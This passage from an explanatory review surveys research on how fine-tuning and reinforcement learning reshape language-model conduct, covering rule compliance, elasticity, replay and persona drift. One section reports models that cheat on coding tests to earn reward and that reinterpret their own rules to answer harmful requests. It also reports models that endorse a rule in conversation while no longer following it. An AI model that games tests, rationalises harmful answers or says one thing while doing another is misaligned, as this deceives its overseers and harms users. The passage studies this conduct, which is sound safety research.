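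When the motives later conflicted, this model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the Charter's choice, and the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. A model trained on documents about profit made the profitable choice 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, down from 92%.

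The formula makes the imbalance between 190 million tokens and 164 examples less surprising. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they don't change the odds. If each of the 164 were only 1.1 times as likely under the profit motive as under the Charter, together they would multiply the odds in favour of the profit motive by about six million. The real changes were smaller than this suggests, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

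The conflicting examples also made the model follow the Charter less and less as the Charter's crew became more expensive, whereas without them it kept following the Charter. When the researchers asked about the Charter in conversation, though, the two models answered equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate. A developer who only questioned them would not have noticed that one had largely stopped acting on it.

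Baines and colleagues then tested whether documents can teach rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrates. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the Charter's seven clauses. All the models learned those five, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

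In a second setting, the models trained on documents about Python 4, an imaginary programming language, and then on solutions that used half of its special rules. Models of every size used the other half less as fine-tuning went on. Most of these results come from a single training run in simple invented worlds, and developers may have better unpublished methods. Still, demonstrations are most likely to leave out rare hazards, and in both settings a written description was an unreliable substitute for a demonstration.

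## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model's conduct

A language model already has habits from its earlier training when reinforcement learning begins. Outsiders can rarely trace a habit to its source, because most developers keep their pretraining data private. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on known mixtures of public data.

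### Selecting a format from the pretraining data

Most mixtures contained mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions are simple programs, OpenMathInstruct1's are programs in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2's are in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on grade-school maths questions. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, whatever the format.

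A model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three sets began by mixing the formats. Within one pass through the questions, it was writing almost everything in TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most during this shift. In most runs, the model came to favour the format in which it had been most accurate after pretraining. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same data, settled on ordinary language instead, although that had been its least common format. Zhao and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at solving problems in words.

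Reinforcement learning also made a model's choices more consistent where they had no obvious bearing on correctness. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used two kinds of quotation mark around the notes in its programs, but by the end consistently used one. With a KL penalty, the best policy would keep the original ratio between equally rewarded choices, so here training narrowed the model's style more than the reward required.

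Reinforcement learning did not always move a model to its most accurate answer format. One model was trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers were in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM's. A second model, trained with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar split. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but reinforcement learning moved it to OpenMathInstruct1's format. Its accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end of training, finishing below the first model's.

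Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning but do not explain it. Mei and colleagues' convergence theorem does not rule out such a failure, because real language models do not meet its assumptions. The two models looked much alike before reinforcement learning, so a developer who measured only how often each format appeared could not have predicted that they would end up with different formats.

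With the KL penalty coefficient raised from 0.001 to 0.01, the model trained on all three sets still gave some answers in ordinary language, at about the same accuracy. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts would be right also held steady, whereas at 0.001 it fell slightly late in training. Removing the penalty made little difference to performance, so at 0.001 it was probably too weak to matter.

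Reinforcement learning can also leave a model with more than one style. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used an invented arithmetic, with arbitrary symbols for numbers, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on familiar sums. Half the problems asked for the result of applying several operations to a given starting number, and the rest gave the result and asked for the starting number. They used demonstrations to train one version of the model to work forward through the operations, another to work backward, and a third to do either at random.

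All three versions solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, but the version with both methods passed 95%. It learned to work forward when asked for the result and backward when asked for the starting number, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. The models developed no new methods, but they became better at carrying out the ones they had, provided the new problems were harder than the demonstrated ones.

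When 90% of the training problems suited working forward, about 90% of the model's answers worked forward. The model had learned when to use each method, but counting answers alone could suggest that training had strengthened a general habit. Measures of conduct may be misread in the same way. If a coding assistant asks for confirmation less often after training, it may have become bolder in general, or it may have learned to stop asking only in the kind of task that dominated its training.

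### Is the starting probability a limit?

If reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours, it should not produce one that the model lacks at the start. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce the line more often and others to avoid it, and left the rest unmodified. They then used reinforcement learning to reward only outputs that contained the exact line. The table shows how often the models produced it before and after reinforcement learning.

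| Model | Unmodified | Made more likely by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

All the copies that had learned to avoid the line stayed at 0%.

The unmodified models differ in size and training as well as in starting probability, so comparing the 3.5% and 0.5% cases doesn't isolate the effect of starting probability. Comparing copies of the same model is more informative. Qwen3-1.7B ended at 10% when it started at 0.5%, and at 98.7% when it started at 14%. At 0.5%, it gets a reward only about once in 200 attempts. The length of training matters too, since Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for 40 steps before it learned the line. The zeros are approximate, because a model that never produces the line in the 10,000 samples used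 here could still have a probability of up to about 3 in 10,000.

Clay and colleagues then tried a dense reward, which gave more partial credit the fewer single-character changes the output needed to match the target. This raised the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%. For the copy that already produced the line 14% of the time, the dense reward worked less well than the all-or-nothing reward, probably because it also rewarded near misses.

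Partial credit made a bigger difference on a competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

In one experiment, a model had to count the pairs of integers from $-100$ to $100$ that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 of them and the other 51, with one in common, which makes 117. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered correctly 3.9% of the time. Training that rewarded only the right answer raised this to 10%, while partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Some of the successful solutions combined the steps differently from the solution that the researchers had taught another copy of the model.

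The copy trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% with both rewards. With partial credit, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, so it relearned many of the steps without reaching the end. Training a model against the right answer is harsher than never showing it the answer, so this result may not apply to behaviours that are merely absent. The test also used only 128 samples, too few to rule out a success rate of 2%.

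How far the prior limits learning depends on the feedback and on which parts of a behaviour the model already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes between being able to carry out each step of a solution and ever producing a complete one. In tests on three small models, some versions that had mastered every step still failed to improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a full solution that could earn a reward. A modest amount of supervised training on how to combine the steps made it effective.

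These experiments measure a model's answers rather than its style. Researchers can give partial credit on a maths problem because they can list the steps towards the answer, but partial credit is harder to define for a well-judged refusal.

Another of Clay and colleagues' experiments bears more directly on style, because the reward was random and so favoured no answer. With a KL penalty, the best policy would be the prior. In practice, the models changed in ways that depended on the prompts. With 100 maths prompts, a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model gave slightly less random answers. Its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, its answers became much more random after about 400 steps, and all three abilities collapsed.

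A Qwen model that was already strong at maths improved further when trained with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts. Clay and colleagues propose that because a model samples its most probable answers most often, random rewards mostly reinforce those answers, especially when a few prompts keep recurring. If this is right, training can strengthen a habit that the reward doesn't favour.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

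A habit that training seems to have replaced might also return. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing text, in which more probable text gets a shorter code. Suppose a model fits a large pretraining dataset $D_1$ and a small alignment dataset $D_2$, and we add a little data of a third kind. Ji and colleagues derive that the model's fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

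$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as much.

The derivation assumes that the model fits all the data jointly and that the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, which gives the latest data more influence than expected from their size.

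To test the claim, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

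However, the second dataset in these experiments taught the opposite of the first, so it would have pushed the models in that direction even without any pull from pretraining. Another experiment compared successive checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This may show a pull towards pretraining, or only that a model easily returns to a state it has already been in.

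Later work has built on the idea and challenged it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity from whole datasets to individual training examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of the same reversals. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their theory, a step of fine-tuning changes it in proportion to

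$$S(1-S)\,\big[\,F - S\,N^{+} + (1-S)\,N^{-}\,\big].$$

Here $F$ measures how much more the new data resemble the model's aligned answers than its misaligned ones. $N^{+}$ and $N^{-}$ measure how narrow each group of answers is. A group's narrowness is 1 if the model always gives the same answer, and 0.1 if it is equally likely to give any of ten answers.

Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, its unsafe answers are spread over ten possibilities, and the new data have nothing to do with safety, so $F$ is zero. The bracket is −0.08 if the model has ten equally likely safe answers and −0.89 if it has only one, so safety declines about eleven times as fast in the second case. The pull depends on how safe the model currently is and how varied its answers are; the pretraining data do not appear in the formula.

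Huang and colleagues tested this by training models for safety on replies that ranged from one fixed template to a variety of styles, then fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied replies deteriorated faster. This test avoids the weakness in Ji and colleagues' test because the second dataset didn't teach unsafe behaviour. Models fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned also recovered within a few steps of training on harmless data. Elasticity predicts this too, because these models were returning to their original behaviour.

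Huang and colleagues also report a finding that elasticity does not explain. They taught models a behaviour, reversed it until the scores were back near their original level, and then taught it again. The models relearned faster the longer the first round of training had lasted, so that training had left a trace that was not visible in the scores. The same was true of bad behaviour, and a misaligned model that seemed to have recovered could become misaligned again after a few steps. They did not measure the forces in their theory directly, and the theory agrees with the experiments only qualitatively.

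*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that misaligned models simply revert to their pretrained state. It compares seven models misaligned by narrow fine-tuning with their pretrained versions on 320 questions about harmful subjects. Typical harmlessness scores differed in all seven cases. Across the questions, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores would account for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's.

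### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

The experiments on elasticity used supervised fine-tuning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied what happens when reinforcement learning rewards conduct that a model has learned to avoid. They began with gpt-oss-20b, an openly released reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote a constitution with five rules. The model had to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The last two rules made it easy to see whether training had worked, since the original model had neither preference.

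The models learned the rules from synthetic documents, then from example answers, and finally from reinforcement learning in which another language model judged whether they had followed the constitution. Afterwards they almost always chose the American company and the listed cheese.

In the first test, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. The original model's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise further, but they still reached 65%.

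A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as long, so that rule did not account for the delay. Reminding the models of their constitution after the training did not restore their refusals.

The rule affected how the models justified their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that the rules did not apply. One described a shiv as "just a small weapon", and another reasoned that credit-card fraud was a non-lethal crime. The original model reasoned this way in only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. The character-trained models could still refer to their rules, but now interpreted them too narrowly to prevent the rewarded behaviour.

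The second test used coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. On test problems that no honest solution could pass, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating, even though some of those questions were about gaming a metric.

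More of the character survived outside the behaviour that earned the reward. After the coding training, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more often on an honesty test, while the character-trained models lied barely more often than before. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the new reward did not oppose it. All the models also took harmful actions more often when acting as agents in fictional workplace scenarios, especially after the training on harmful requests.

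Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for the rules, another said that the model must follow them because they were in its constitution, and the last derived the other rules from American interests. The choice of version made little difference to what survived or to how the models justified breaking the rules. In Li and colleagues' work on model specifications, by contrast, explaining the values behind the rules sharply reduced such reinterpretation. But Li and colleagues did not then reward the models for breaking the rules, and their explanation may be more convincing than one that derives a ban on harm from national interest.

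The study used one model of one size and trained it only once on each constitution. The rewards were also deliberately perverse, and half of the prompts in the first test carried the maths rewriting. Trained values have lasted better in less hostile conditions, as in two studies that Khursheed and colleagues cite. Kutasov and colleagues reported that the effects of training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reported that the effects of training against covert misconduct weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning for general capabilities. The later training did not reward the opposite behaviour in either case, which Khursheed and colleagues suggest may be why the values survived.

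They also cite *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), where models rewarded for beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training. However, later training can weaken a trait even when it doesn't oppose it. OpenAI found that some effects of its midtraining on good conduct disappeared during ordinary training for capabilities, and the preference for America eroded in a similar way.

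### Replaying old experience

One way to protect earlier lessons is replay, which means continuing to train on the old data along with the new. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied its effect in very small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each network chose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct in 144 situations, which differed in how much was at stake on each side. In 60 of them, the human environment never rewarded the task, so choosing it counted as a violation.

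The networks first learned in the human environment and encountered each situation about 139 times. They then moved to a sandbox that always rewarded the task, where they encountered each situation about 21 more times. Networks without replay trained only on the latest experience, while those with full replay trained on random samples from their whole history. One kind of network learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and the other used reinforcement learning to repeat its own rewarded actions. The table gives the probability of a violation after the sandbox.

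| What the network learned to do | Without replay | With full replay |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the rewarded action | 0.999 | 0.12 |
| Repeat its own rewarded actions | 1.0 | at most 0.0001 |

The two results with replay differ because the networks were learning different things. By the end, about 21 of a network's 160 experiences in each of these situations (13%) had rewarded the task, which is close to the predicting network's violation rate of 12%. The network trained by reinforcement learning favoured the action that had earned rewards more often, so a minority of contrary experiences barely affected it. By the same reasoning, it should switch once most of its experience comes from the sandbox.

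With replay, the number of sandbox exposures needed to raise the predicting network's violation rate to one half grew almost in proportion to its earlier training in the human environment. After 14 exposures to each situation in the human environment, it took 15 sandbox exposures. After 139 it took 129, and after 1,389 it took 1,197. Without replay, a single sandbox exposure to each situation was enough, however long the earlier training had lasted.

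Replay also preserves bad lessons. When the predicting network trained in the sandbox first, the version with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds in the human environment. Without replay, the rate fell below 10% within about 30 rounds. Replay also did not guarantee good conduct in unfamiliar situations. Before it entered the sandbox, the reinforcement-learning network with full replay never broke the rule in the situations it had trained on. But in a test where the task's stakes were twice as high as any it had met, it chose the task 69% of the time, even though the conduct stakes were at a level where humans had never rewarded the task.

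These networks are far simpler than language models, and Brennan and colleagues only propose an experiment to test whether the results carry over. Some existing evidence suggests they might, since the old safety examples that restored caution in Minder and colleagues' models were a form of replay. The constitutional questions in Khursheed and colleagues' coding experiment served a similar purpose but did not reduce cheating, probably because they were single-turn conversations, while the models learned to cheat over many steps of programming. In the small networks, replay covered the situations in which the new reward conflicted with the rule.

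### Losing a persona that the reward never mentions

A reward can also weaken a trait that it does not penalise. Oh and colleagues tested how well models trained on checkable answers adopt a role given in the prompt. They first had two existing models solve maths problems in the manner of a kindergartener. Another language model judged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more childlike in 50% of the comparisons, and the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on verifiable rewards, in 33%. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that the rewards were responsible.

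In a controlled test, the researchers used several methods to train copies of one model on grade-school maths. They then scored how consistently each copy stayed in character during role-play and measured its accuracy on harder maths problems under various personas.

| Training on maths | Role-play consistency | Accuracy with worst and best persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 28.6%, 46.0% |
| Copying standard solutions | 2.53 | 30.3%, 37.2% |
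| Copying solutions written in character | 3.31 | 24.8%, 41.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without personas | 3.06 | 34.0%, 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with personas in the prompts | 3.41 | 41.0%, 48.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse at staying in character, although the reward depended only on the answers. Training it to copy standard solutions caused a decline five times as large, so this kind of loss is not unique to reinforcement learning. The scores cover only assigned roles, so they do not measure whether a model keeps the values of its usual assistant persona.

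To remedy this, Oh and colleagues added a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt and left the reward unchanged. The model then trained on maths in many personas instead of only its default one, so the reward could improve its answers in each. This raised role-play consistency above its original level. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy was seven percentage points higher with the worst persona and one point lower with the best.
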